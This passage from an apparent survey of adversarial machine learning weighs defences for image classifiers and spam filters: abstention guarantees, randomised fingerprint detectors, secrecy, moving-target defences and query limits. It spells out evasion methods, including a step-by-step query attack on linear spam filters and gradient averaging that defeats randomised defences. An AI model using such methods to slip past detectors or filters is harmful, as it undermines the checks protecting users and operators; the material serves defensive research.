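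On the line, suppose all the training points are negative and h labels every point negative. An attacker who puts thousands of test points inside the short interval where the true label is positive creates a dense cluster that contains no training points. A classifier that labels only an interval around that cluster positive fits the training data but differs from h on thousands of test points, so Rejectron abstains there. The attacker can avoid this only by submitting fewer points that h gets wrong.

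The general proof that errors are rare uses the fact that f belongs to C. Suppose h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those still in S. Then f would disagree with h on those inputs while agreeing with it on the training data, so the algorithm would have found a large enough disagreement to keep running.

Rejectron rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. It never removes training examples from S, because every c it considers agrees with h on all of them. The original test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it is unlikely to remove many of those either. To bound how many it removes, we need to limit the complexity of C, measured by its VC dimension d. This is the largest number of points to which the rules in C can give every possible combination of labels. For intervals on a line, d is 2.

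With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors among the test inputs and the share of abstentions on the original, unaltered test inputs are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, with a million training examples, a million test inputs and δ = 0.01, ε* is about 0.92 per cent, which allows about 9,200 wrong answers. Choosing a smaller ε allows fewer errors but raises the limit on abstentions roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Ruling out every error requires ε below 1/n. The formula's limit on abstentions is then more than 8,000 per cent of the ordinary inputs, so it has no effect.

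A better algorithm could not avoid this in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, no learner can keep the expected total of the two shares below a constant times √(d/n). Without an attacker, ordinary learning achieves roughly d/n. The guarantees are weaker still if no rule in C is perfect. If the best rule mislabels 2 per cent of inputs (η = 0.02), their bound of √(η/8) implies that no learner can guarantee to keep both shares below 5 per cent.

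They also tested a simplified version on eight handwritten letters. For each letter, the attacker took the first image that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies, changing a single pixel by at most 4 brightness steps out of 256. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, an existing network that learns during training when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on ordinary letters and 76.78 per cent on the attacked test set. Its abstention rate barely changed, rising from 21 to 24 per cent. The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and abstains where the difference is clear. With a suitable threshold, it kept both errors and unnecessary abstentions low.

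The impossibility argument assumes a fixed model, so it does not apply to the theorem. The attacker can predict which S will follow from any batch, but changing the batch to exploit S also changes S. If the learner keeps S and uses it on later inputs, the guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the batch. An attacker who studies the finished classifier and changes tactics is again attacking a fixed model. The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting rule in C, which nobody knows how to guarantee for large neural networks.

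### One input at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that answers each input as it arrives. A car reading road signs has to work this way because it cannot wait for a batch. In each of T rounds, the learner sees either a clean input from a fixed distribution or one that an attacker has injected, without knowing which. It answers 0 or 1 or abstains, and then learns the true label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

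If the learner cannot abstain, the attacker can cause any number of mistakes, even when the true rule is very simple. Suppose the label is 1 for every number from some unknown threshold *a* upwards, and 0 below it. The attacker keeps submitting the midpoint of the interval in which *a* could still lie. Whatever the learner answers each time, some remaining value of *a* makes that answer wrong.

When the learner may abstain and knows the distribution of clean inputs, a few mistakes are enough to pin down the threshold. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a method that measures how much the learner still has to find out. For the threshold, let p be the chance that a clean input falls in the undecided interval. The measure is

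Θ = 1 + βp

where β is a number that the learner chooses. When an input falls in the undecided interval, the learner calculates what Θ would become under each possible label. If both values stay large, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value. If this turns out to be wrong, the smaller value applies, and Θ falls to three quarters of its previous level or less. Since Θ starts at no more than 1 + β and never drops below 1, the learner can make at most log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β.

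With a million rounds and β set to a million, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average. The limit on mistakes holds no matter how many inputs the attacker injects or how they choose them. The attacker can't cause another mistake by repeating an input that caused one, because the learner has seen its true label and discarded every threshold that contradicts it.

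For a general class of rules, the limit on mistakes is d times as large. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) restates an earlier result by Goel and colleagues, who proved a limit proportional to d² log T, with at most 6d expected abstentions on clean inputs. They conjectured that d² could be reduced to d, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that it could.

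These results depend heavily on knowing the distribution of clean inputs. Edelman and Goel's *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that without this knowledge, the expected total of mistakes and unnecessary abstentions over T rounds must grow at least as fast as √T for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1. Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gives the first guarantee in this setting for every class of finite VC dimension, with a total that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The guarantee applies to an attacker who fixes all the injected inputs in advance.

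Blanchard and colleagues settled the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for that weaker attacker. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can limit its mistakes to the order of T^α while abstaining on about dT^(1−α) clean inputs. For some classes, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. At α = 0, the number of mistakes stays bounded however long the deployment lasts, but the bound on abstentions grows in proportion to T and no longer ensures useful coverage. For attackers who adapt as they go, guarantees are known only for some classes, including linear classifiers.

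Like the batch theorem, this work replaces the fixed model with one that changes, and it limits mistakes without ruling them out. A spam filter might tolerate 48 mistakes in a million messages, but a thief with a stolen phone may need only one. The learner also needs true labels, at least for the inputs it answers. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next and soon receives the right answer automatically, but a car that has misread a stop sign may get no such correction.

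### Detecting an attack is almost as hard as resisting it

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for small changes to an image, abstaining on manipulated images is closely linked to labelling them correctly, although abstaining sounds much easier. One can use a model that detects attacks within distance ε to build a classifier that labels images correctly despite changes of up to ε/2.

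Suppose a model labels a clean photograph x′ correctly, and on any image within ε of x′ it either gives the correct label or abstains. An attacker changes x′ by at most ε/2 to produce x. The defender searches all images within ε/2 of x for one on which the model does not abstain, and returns the model's label for that image. The search always succeeds, because x′ is within ε/2 of x and the model does not abstain on it. Any image the search finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x′, so its label is correct.

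The search would be far too slow in practice, but the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr used this to sanity-check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known, which is a strong reason to doubt them.

The same reasoning applies to a model that could win the bird-or-bicycle contest by making no confident mistakes at all. Around each photograph it labels, the model would be a perfect detector within any distance that leaves people's judgement unchanged. The search would therefore turn it into a robust classifier for at least 80 per cent of ordinary photographs. Even with the option to abstain, a defender would in effect have to solve most of the problem of small changes, which remains unsolved.

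This argument does not prove impossibility. Converting a detector into a classifier is so slow that a fast detector may still be easier to build than a fast classifier. The argument also gives no way to label a new kind of image that lies far from every image the model accepts, so abstaining on such images could still be much easier than classifying them.

### Fewer mistakes or mistakes that are harder to exploit

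Gilmer and colleagues argue that removing most of a classifier's mistakes helps, even if nobody can remove them all. When a defender is unsure what attackers want and can do, they write, a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should only be easier to attack. They recommend assuming that any defence that raises the error rate on ordinary test inputs makes a system less secure. They also want researchers to measure errors on images with random noise, shifts and rotations, since an unskilled attacker is likely to try those first.

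Goodfellow, a co-author, set out a different view in a separate part of the same paper. He holds that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases, and that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, common to many models, and repeatable by an attacker. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value in a photograph by the same small amount, up or down, depending on which increases the model's error. The images it produces occupy zero volume in the input space, yet most undefended models get them wrong.

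Goodfellow would instead weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often the defender expects attacks. The paper reproduces a comparison of an undefended model and two hardened ones under small pixel changes. One hardened model was preferable to the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. The other was never the best choice.

In his later article, Goodfellow adds that neither a lower error rate nor a smaller volume of errors stops an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it. The disagreement is largely about which attacker the defender faces. If the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, an attacker who knows nothing about the model and tries ordinary images needs ten times as many attempts on average, which helps the defender if each attempt is slow or expensive. An attacker who can calculate where the mistakes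 are benefits little from there being more of them. Gilmer and colleagues themselves cite the two-spheres experiment as a sign of how hard it can be to secure a model against a powerful attacker.

Goodfellow has the stronger argument when the attacker has white-box access. A phone that accepts one wrong face is less safe than a phone that accepts a billion if a thief can work out the one face from the code but nobody can find any of the billion. But many real attackers are closer to the unskilled kind that Gilmer and colleagues worry about, and reducing the number of errors does slow them down.

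### Systems small enough to check completely

For a small enough system, the defender can remove every confident mistake and prove it. The classifier with nine black-and-white pixels made mistakes on four of its 512 possible images. If the defender adds those four to a list of images on which the model abstains, no confident mistake remains, and coverage is 508/512, or 99.2 per cent, when all images are equally common. The only premise of the impossibility argument that no longer holds is that the model errs somewhere on O. The model is still fixed, and the attacker may still have a copy and unlimited time.

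Such a check needs a specification, which states the true label of every input in O and identifies the inputs outside O. A program can serve as the specification for some tasks, such as noughts and crosses. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards. The program can play out every continuation from a board to determine whether the player to move can force a win. A defender could compare a network's answer with the program's on every legal board, and have the network abstain wherever the two differ.

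If no program can give the true labels, people have to, and far fewer inputs can be checked. The rates assumed in the table are a million images per second for a computer that checks against a program's labels, and one image per second for a person who labels without stopping.

| Black-and-white image | Possible images | Computer with a program | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 pixels | 65,536 | under 0.1 seconds | 18 hours |
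| 5 by 5 pixels | 34 million | 34 seconds | 388 days |
| 6 by 6 pixels | 69 billion | 19 hours | 2,200 years |
| 7 by 7 pixels | 560 trillion | 18 years | 18 million years |
| 8 by 8 pixels | 1.8 × 10^19 | 580,000 years | 580 billion years |

A thousand computers could finish the 7-by-7 check in about a week, but the 8-by-8 check would take them more than five centuries. In special cases, mathematical structure can remove the need to list every input, as it did for the simpler network on the two spheres. But for birds and bicycles, the specification is people's judgement, which nobody has written down in a form that a computer could check a model against.

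## The case for hiding or changing the model

Nobody can check a photograph classifier against every possible image, so its defender must assume that some mistakes remain. An attacker who wants to find one in private needs a copy that behaves like the real system. The defender could therefore leave the mistakes in place and try to make the copy useless, either by keeping part of the system secret or by changing the model after deployment.

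### Refusing repeated inputs

Goodfellow's example of a changing model is the memorisation defence. The classifier stores every input it receives and abstains when the same input comes back, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a known mistake. Without a memory, his CIFAR-10 classifier, which mislabels 2 per cent of ordinary images, got nearly all of an attacker's 10,000 submissions wrong. With one, the attacker does best by sending a different image each time, which causes about 200 mistakes. The error rate under attack is then no higher on average than the rate on ordinary images, and it is lower if the attacker repeats images.

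If the attacker wants one particular wrong label, the classifier can answer a repeated input with a random class instead of abstaining. With ten classes, it then gives the attacker's chosen label one time in ten. This would help an attacker who will accept any mistake, since a random answer is wrong nine times in ten.

The defence also affects honest users. When somebody sends one email to two people, both recipients' mail programs may send it to the same server to be classified, and the server abstains the second time. If the filter treats an abstention as spam, the second person never sees the message.

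An attacker can also avoid exact repeats. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each with 255 alternatives, so an image known to be misclassified has 783,360 variants that differ from it in one value. Many of these probably fool the classifier too, and the classifier has none of them in memory. Goodfellow expects the defender to respond by rejecting near matches as well, but he does not analyse which side would eventually win. His limit of r therefore applies only to attackers who send exact copies or new ordinary images.

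A white-box attacker can defeat the memorisation defence without any such variants. A classifier with an error rate of 2 per cent gets 10,000 of about 500,000 different labelled images wrong. The attacker finds these images using a private copy of the classifier, then sends each one once. The classifier has seen none of them before, so it gets them all wrong. The defence is even weaker against an attacker who needs only one success, such as the thief with a stolen phone, because the classifier always answers an input the first time.

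Goodfellow calls the defence impractical and offers it only as a "hello world" example, to show that a changing model can withstand a simple attack that breaks every fixed model whose error rate is above zero.

### A fresh detector for every input

Offline screening also defeats detectors of adversarial images. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) considers a fixed detector that catches 99.9 per cent of such images. An attacker with a copy of the detector makes 3,000 adversarial images, tests them on the copy and finds about three that get past. The attacker then sends only those images, which the real detector also misses.

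Fisher and colleagues propose a large family of detectors, with the defender picking one or more at random for each input. The attacker may have copies of all the detectors but cannot know which ones will check the next image.

They build each detector from "fingerprints", small random sets of neurons inside the classifier. For the class "toucan", for example, they take 400 pictures of toucans and 400 pictures of other things, altered so that the classifier labels them "toucan". They pick 50 neurons at random and average their activity on each picture. If the averages differ enough between the real toucans and the altered pictures, they keep the set as a fingerprint. They expect such sets to exist because an attack changes mainly the neurons that decide the label, while the activity of many others still reflects the true class.

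When the classifier labels a new image y, the detector calculates the average activity Fᵢ for each of its fingerprints and accepts the image if

Σ log P_clean(Fᵢ | y) − Σ log P_attack(Fᵢ | y) > log α

The two probabilities measure how likely each average would be for a genuine member of the class and for an impostor. The defender sets the threshold α, and raising it catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

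Fisher and colleagues tested the method on a million images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using two classifiers and two standard attacks. They also compared it with two simpler rules. The detectors caught 93.6 to 99.9 per cent of the attacks, with false alarms on 1 to 5 per cent of clean images.

However, those rates do not measure how much the random draw helps. Fisher and colleagues sampled 100,000 fingerprints and selected the best 20, so they appear to have measured a fixed set. Their attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector. They also used clean images only if the classifier labelled them correctly with at least 50 per cent confidence, which excludes the ordinary mistakes that the test set attack uses. Since then, nobody seems to have published a test in which an attacker targets the fingerprints.

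A system that picks its detector at random is still a fixed model with fixed probabilities, so an attacker can test candidate images in private and keep the one that fools the most detectors. How much this testing helps depends on how the detectors' failures are distributed. In each row below, the detectors miss 0.1 per cent of adversarial images on average.

| How the misses are distributed | Chance that an image which has passed one random detector also passes the next |
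|---|---|
| Every image fools 1 detector in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 image in 100 fools a tenth of the detectors, and the others fool none | 10% |
| 1 image in 1,000 fools every detector, and the others fool none | 100% |

In the first row, screening does not help the attacker, who needs 693 live submissions for an even chance of one success. In the second, an image that survives screening has a better than even chance of success within seven submissions. In the third, the random draw offers no protection. Fisher and colleagues recognise that the detectors must not be highly correlated, and they want a family of detectors so large that an attacker cannot find an image that fools all of them, even if one exists. A large family alone does not ensure this, because an attacker does not have to test every combination. A bank of 1,000 fingerprints allows about 3 × 10^41 sets of 20, but an attacker can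 estimate how often an image passes by testing it on a few hundred random sets.

### Defences that only confused the attack

Earlier random defences failed in much this way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers all claimed that their defences resisted white-box attackers who make small changes to an input. Most such attackers follow the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the model's error. Seven of the defences relied on making the gradient useless, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscating it. Inputs that fooled the models still existed, and better attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

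One of the broken defences resized each image at random and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8 per cent, and they had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient at each step over a random sample of the combinations of size and border, not all of them, and this gave a direction that worked for nearly all. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. For another defence, which switches off neurons at random, averaging over ten runs at each step was enough.

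A defence can obfuscate its gradients without using randomness. One called thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is no use to an attacker. The designers combined this with training on adversarial examples and reported 80 per cent accuracy under a white-box attack. But images made to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67 per cent. A black-box attack like this should never beat a white-box one, so the designers must have run the white-box attack badly. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent.

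Lucas and colleagues later investigated whether randomness helps a defence against a sound attack. Two of the three defences they studied resisted white-box attacks about as well with frozen noise as in their original form. Freezing the noise weakened the third, which cleans images with an image generator. However, alternating between just two noise patterns brought its accuracy under attack back to 83 per cent, and cycling through three matched the original's 88 per cent. They attribute most of the protection to the cleaning, since so few patterns would add little unpredictability.

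Randomness also has a drawback when nobody is attacking. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) surveys defences that include random weights in the network and reports that randomness makes gradients more variable but can reduce overall performance.

### What a defender may keep secret

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object to testing defences against an attacker who knows everything about the system. They accept that an attacker may know the classifier, because the best designs are common knowledge and an attacker can train something similar. But they think only an insider could supply full details of the detector that guards it in a security-sensitive setting. Organisations have other defences against insiders, such as restricting access to information and watching for suspicious behaviour, so Miller and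 colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a detector to stop insiders too. They suspect the white-box standard may be impossible to meet even in theory.

They add that a defender can keep even an insider from knowing everything about the system. If the system has several defences and uses the computer's clock to choose one at random for each input, nobody can know in advance which one it will use. This proposal came five years before the fingerprint method, which Fisher and colleagues describe as the first randomised detection method against an attacker with full knowledge.

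Tests of Miller and colleagues' own detector show how much secrecy can help. They made small adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images. At most about 13 per cent of the images fooled both the classifier and the detector when the attacker knew only the classifier, rising to about 25 per cent when the attacker knew both. These percentages assume the attacker submits every image. An attacker with a copy of a fixed detector would test the images first and submit only the quarter that work, while one without a copy would need about eight live tries on average for one success.

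Keeping a detector secret also conflicts with abstaining openly. Miller and colleagues note that an attacker may have no natural way to query a hidden detector, but a system that answers "don't know" whenever it suspects an attack provides one. They advise against giving that answer if the attacker might see it. A defender who follows this advice must act on the suspicion without revealing it, which is easier for a spam filter than for a phone lock.

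Carlini and colleagues argue against secret designs and apply Kerckhoffs' principle even to defences meant only for black-box attackers. They allow a small secret if the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system. Fresh randomness qualifies if the defender assumes that the attacker knows its distribution. A fixed list of numbers added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected output from the one received.

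The two sides therefore agree about random choices made separately for each input. They disagree about whether an attacker will know the detector's design and training. Miller and colleagues think the attacker often won't, while Carlini and colleagues think the attacker eventually will. Carlini and colleagues have the better rule for judging a defence that others will copy, because attackers can read the published method. Miller and colleagues may be right about a fraudster attacking a bank's private system. Neither argument for secrecy helps much when the maker sells the whole system in a phone or a car, because a buyer can take it apart.

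A secret key can also meet both conditions without correcting any wrong labels. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a key that reorders and rescales the channels inside a network. If the key multiplies one channel's output by five, the next layer divides by five, so the network still computes the same function. The attacker knows the mechanism but not the key, which stays in a protected part of the processor. The method is meant to stop people from tampering with the parameters, and for that purpose it helps that the answers never change. But it also leaves A_u unchanged, so someone who queries the model gets the same mistakes with any key. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence against black-box attackers who use a model's scores. If such a defence multiplies all the scores for an image by the same positive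 number, the same label still has the highest score, so any mistake remains.

### How the secret leaks

A model's parameters work poorly as a secret key because the defender can replace them only by training a new model, and an attacker can learn about them from the model's outputs. The attacker may not even need the outputs, because an input that fools one model often fools another, a tendency known as transfer.

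Carlini and Wagner tested whether hiding a model protects it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They gave half the training images to a defender and the other half to an attacker, and had each train a network to recognise both ordinary classes and adversarial images. The attacker knew the defender's method but never saw its parameters or training data. Images made to fool the attacker's network also fooled the defender's, and needed only slightly larger changes than those needed to fool an undefended network.

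An attacker who can query the model can make a closer copy of it. In the procedure described in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), the attacker sends images to the real model, records its labels, and trains a substitute model on the labelled images. The attacker then uses a white-box attack to find images that fool the substitute, and submits them to the real model. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which close to 100 per cent of adversarial images transferred between models that shared a design and training data.

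Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Miller and colleagues trained an 8-layer substitute for a 16-layer classifier of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Over 80 per cent of the images that fooled the substitute also fooled the real classifier, but only 56 per cent produced the intended label. For CIFAR-10, they built a substitute in stages, with batches that grew from 280 to 4,480 queries. Even after the last stage, the substitute was not very accurate, and attacks made with it did not succeed very often.

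Defenders have tried to prevent copying by answering each query with a slightly different random model. Miller and colleagues review one such defence, for a simpler kind of classifier, and find that on some datasets it reduced the success of later attacks only from 80 to 65 per cent. They explain that the random models had to stay accurate to be useful, so the attacker still received mostly correct labels, which are enough to train a good substitute. They prefer to detect the copying. An attacker who queries a model with random noise is easy to spot because no honest user would send it, but one with plenty of real photographs could send those instead and would be harder to spot.

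Mahmood and colleagues designed a defence that openly relies on secret parameters. It combines several networks with simple image transformations. It returns no label for images that fall in "buffer zones" between the classes, so an attacker has to change an image a great deal to move it from one class to another. They gave the attacker the full training set and unlimited queries. The attacks succeeded less than 11 per cent of the time, but the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 11 to 18 percentage points.

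They combine the two costs in a single formula. If the original accuracy is p, the defence lowers it by γ, and attacks succeed at a rate α, then accuracy under attack is

(p − γ)(1 − α)

Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent accurate, the defence lowers that by 15 points, and a tenth of attacks succeed. Accuracy under attack is then 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5 per cent. The undefended classifier would match that if a quarter of attacks succeeded, so the defence is worthwhile only if attacks are common and more than a quarter would otherwise succeed. The test also counted only attacks that made small changes to an image. An unrestricted attacker can start with a new image on the far side of the buffer zone, and the experiment does not show how often the secret parameters would stop that.

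### Changing faster than the attacker can learn

Keeping details of a model secret may still be useful even if they slowly leak, as long as the defender keeps changing them. Goodfellow hopes for a model that is "white fading to black box", meaning that the attacker has a full description of it at one moment, but it then changes so unpredictably that the description soon goes out of date.

Let t be the share of the mistakes found on an old copy of the model that the current model also makes. If the model has not changed, t is 1. If its mistakes have moved at random, t equals r, and the old copy helps the attacker no more than guessing would. Goodfellow's hope requires t to fall close to r before the attacker gets a newer copy. If t were still 0.8, the model would get 80 per cent of the attacker's inputs wrong, even if it changed after every submission. If it changed less often, the attacker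 could also repeat a successful input until the next change.

Miller and colleagues measured a transfer rate of over 80 per cent, which suggests that routine retraining might not lower t much. However, their substitute had learned to imitate the real classifier and their attacks made only small changes, so the figure can't be taken as an estimate of t. An attacker who has saved several old versions of the model can also look for inputs that fool all of them, which would probably raise t.

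Engineers who protect power grids call a similar approach moving target defence. Attackers forge sensor readings to mislead the control room about the state of the grid, and a neural network tries to detect the forgeries. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) replaces the single network with a pool of networks, regularly alters how they classify readings, and combines their answers. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) argues that changing the deployed detector greatly reduces an attacker's chances, because forgeries made for one detector transfer poorly to another. If so, t is low for these detectors, but it may not be for photographs. Grid operators can also alter the physical grid, which changes what true readings look like, whereas a carmaker can't keep redesigning stop signs.

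Even a changing defence can become predictable. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), the attacker learns from readings taken after earlier changes to the grid. An operator who always chooses the highest-scoring change may keep producing similar patterns for the attacker to learn. The paper compares that policy with choosing at random from the feasible options among five generated candidates. *SAGE* (2025), which detects intrusions into computer networks, instead chooses a defence to suit each sample. If the selection rule is fixed and involves no secret, an attacker with a copy of the system can predict every choice, so the system as a whole is still a fixed model.

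A model that learns during deployment also gives attackers a new way to attack it. Miller and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the spammer sent harmless-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The filter treated them as confirmed spam and trained on them, so it learned to associate ordinary words with spam. Goodfellow raises a more basic difficulty, that training updates often ruin a model even when nobody interferes. Developers can test a finished model thoroughly before releasing it, but they cannot yet verify in advance that a training method will keep producing good updates.

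The need for accuracy also limits how much a model can change. Goodfellow points out that the model's boundary between two labels has to stay near the true one, or the model will fail on ordinary inputs. He suggests having the model abstain on inputs near the boundary and asking people to label suspicious inputs. He doubts that changing the model would be enough without such additions, and he recommends limiting each user's queries so that attackers cannot find mistakes faster than updates remove them.

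## The case for limiting queries and raising the attacker's costs

A limit on queries can also protect a model that never changes, as long as the attacker has no copy of the model to search in private. The model still makes mistakes, but finding one takes more queries than the attacker can make or afford.

Security engineers often judge a defence by whether an attack would cost more than it brings in. Statistical malware detectors, for example, all make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues note that defenders often assume a motivated attacker can fool these detectors, so they deploy them where attackers have little financial reason to try. A detector might look for known families of malware that unskilled attackers use. It might also sort programs that have already done damage and send each to the right expert, in which case the malware's author gains little by fooling it.

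An operator can also make a successful attack less valuable. Some researchers imagine a fraudster who alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that this would pay, because a teller who compares the photographed cheque with the transaction will notice the difference, and the bank will reverse the payment sooner. The fraudster might find ordinary forgery more attractive.

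### How many tries the attacker gets

Suppose the attacker may make q tries, and each has an independent chance r of producing a mistake. All q tries fail with probability (1 − r)^q, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)^q

If the chance of success per try, r, is 10^-4 and each account allows 100 tries, an attacker with one account has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. An attacker with many accounts has a much better chance.

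| Accounts | Total tries | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 99.995% |

An attacker who stops at the first mistake uses about 100 accounts on average. If each account costs a dollar, the attack costs about $100, so it is profitable only if the mistake is worth more. Lowering the limit to 50 tries per account doubles the cost, and cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the cost by ten. But a spammer who can reuse a successful message 10,000 times pays only a cent per delivery, so the operator also has to stop the message from working repeatedly.

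A query limit is strongest when an attacker can't get a second allowance. A thief can't open another account on a stolen phone, so they get only the five attempts that Face ID allows. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock the phone at less than one in a million, so five strangers trying once each would have a combined chance of less than about five in a million.

### The price of a failed try

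Some attackers face no fixed budget but run a risk each time they fail, like Goodfellow's intruder, who visits a guarded building in patterned glasses. Suppose a failed try leads to arrest with probability *a*. Each visit then ends in entry with probability r, in arrest with probability (1 − r)*a*, and otherwise in another visit. The chance of getting in before being arrested is

r / (r + (1 − r)*a*)

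If one pair of glasses in a hundred works and the guard arrests half of those who fail, the intruder has about a 2 per cent chance of success, even with unlimited visits.

Goodfellow's forger, who tests fake images from anonymous accounts, runs no such risk. Here *a* is zero, so the formula gives 1 for any error rate above zero, and the forger eventually succeeds. The platform can close each account after a failure, but the forger then only has to pay for a new one. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a pornographic image, which would allow one failure per account.

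The intruders also have less choice than the forger, since they have to fool the system with the face of someone in their own group. Goodfellow therefore thinks a low error rate is a real deterrent at the guarded entrance if attackers have to look for errors on the live system. If they can test the system at home, a low error rate still means they must find someone with both a suitable face and the skills for the job, but he regards this as a mitigating factor and not a complete defence.

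He is less hopeful about detecting fakes. In theory, a forger with enough data and computing power does best by producing images from the same distribution as real ones, and no detector that looks only at the image can then do better than chance. He suggests that cryptographic signatures on genuine pictures may be more useful in the long run.

### Attackers who learn from each answer

The formula for q independent tries underestimates the attacker's chance of success if the attacker can use the result of one try to choose the next. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, analysed a spammer who does this by sending test messages to an account behind the filter. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The difficulty is finding an accepted message that still sells the product.

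They express this as a cost. If xᴬ is the message the spammer would ideally send, the cost of sending x instead is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, such as whether a certain word appears, and aᵢ is the cost of changing it. If every aᵢ is 1 and the features are words, the cost is the number of words added or removed. The spammer wants the cheapest message that the filter accepts.

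Lowd and Meek call a class of classifiers "ACRE learnable", for adversarial classifier reverse engineering, if some method always finds a lowest-cost accepted message in a polynomial number of queries, meaning that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. If the method only guarantees a message with at most k times the minimum cost, the class is "ACRE k-learnable". The attacker does not have to reconstruct the whole classifier in either case.

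Linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, turn out to be easy to evade. When the features can take any numerical value, the attack works as follows:

1. Start with the blocked message and change one feature at a time to match the accepted one. When the filter's answer flips, the last feature changed must affect the total.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message lies at a known, small distance from the threshold.
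3. Move each other feature until the answer flips. The less it has to move, the greater its weight.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, just enough for the filter to accept it.

This gets as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes. Yes-or-no features are harder, because even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the answer is NP-complete. But if every change costs the same, the attacker can still get within twice the minimum. The method starts from the accepted message and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter accepts the result.

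The attacker gets no such help from other classifiers. Suppose a filter accepts exactly two messages, and the spammer knows only the less useful one. A blocked query gives no hint of where the better one is, so the spammer must guess among exponentially many possibilities. The formula for independent tries is then roughly right.

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated the attack on each. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000, for an attacker with a list of 1,000 random words, to 261,000, for one with a dictionary of 23,000 words. More than half the resulting messages had an adversarial cost within 17 per cent of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50 per cent. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered, which made up 16 per cent of runs against one filter and 28 per cent against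 the other. If each account allowed 100 queries, the median attacks would take between 90 and 2,610 accounts. An attack that needs only a polynomial number of queries can therefore still be hard to carry out, although Lowd and Meek point out that they designed the method to be easy to analyse, and that a spammer who knows the field could use far fewer queries.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result to classifiers whose accepted or blocked inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere is an example. Mapping the boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries, but finding a way past the detector with nearly the smallest possible change takes only polynomially many if the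 size of the change is measured by a weighted sum like the one above.

The saving comes mostly from binary search. Suppose the attacker knows that, in one direction, a change of cost 1 is too small to fool the detector and a change of cost 1,000 is enough. The attacker tries the geometric mean, about 32, keeps whichever half of the range still contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary in that direction to within 1 per cent.

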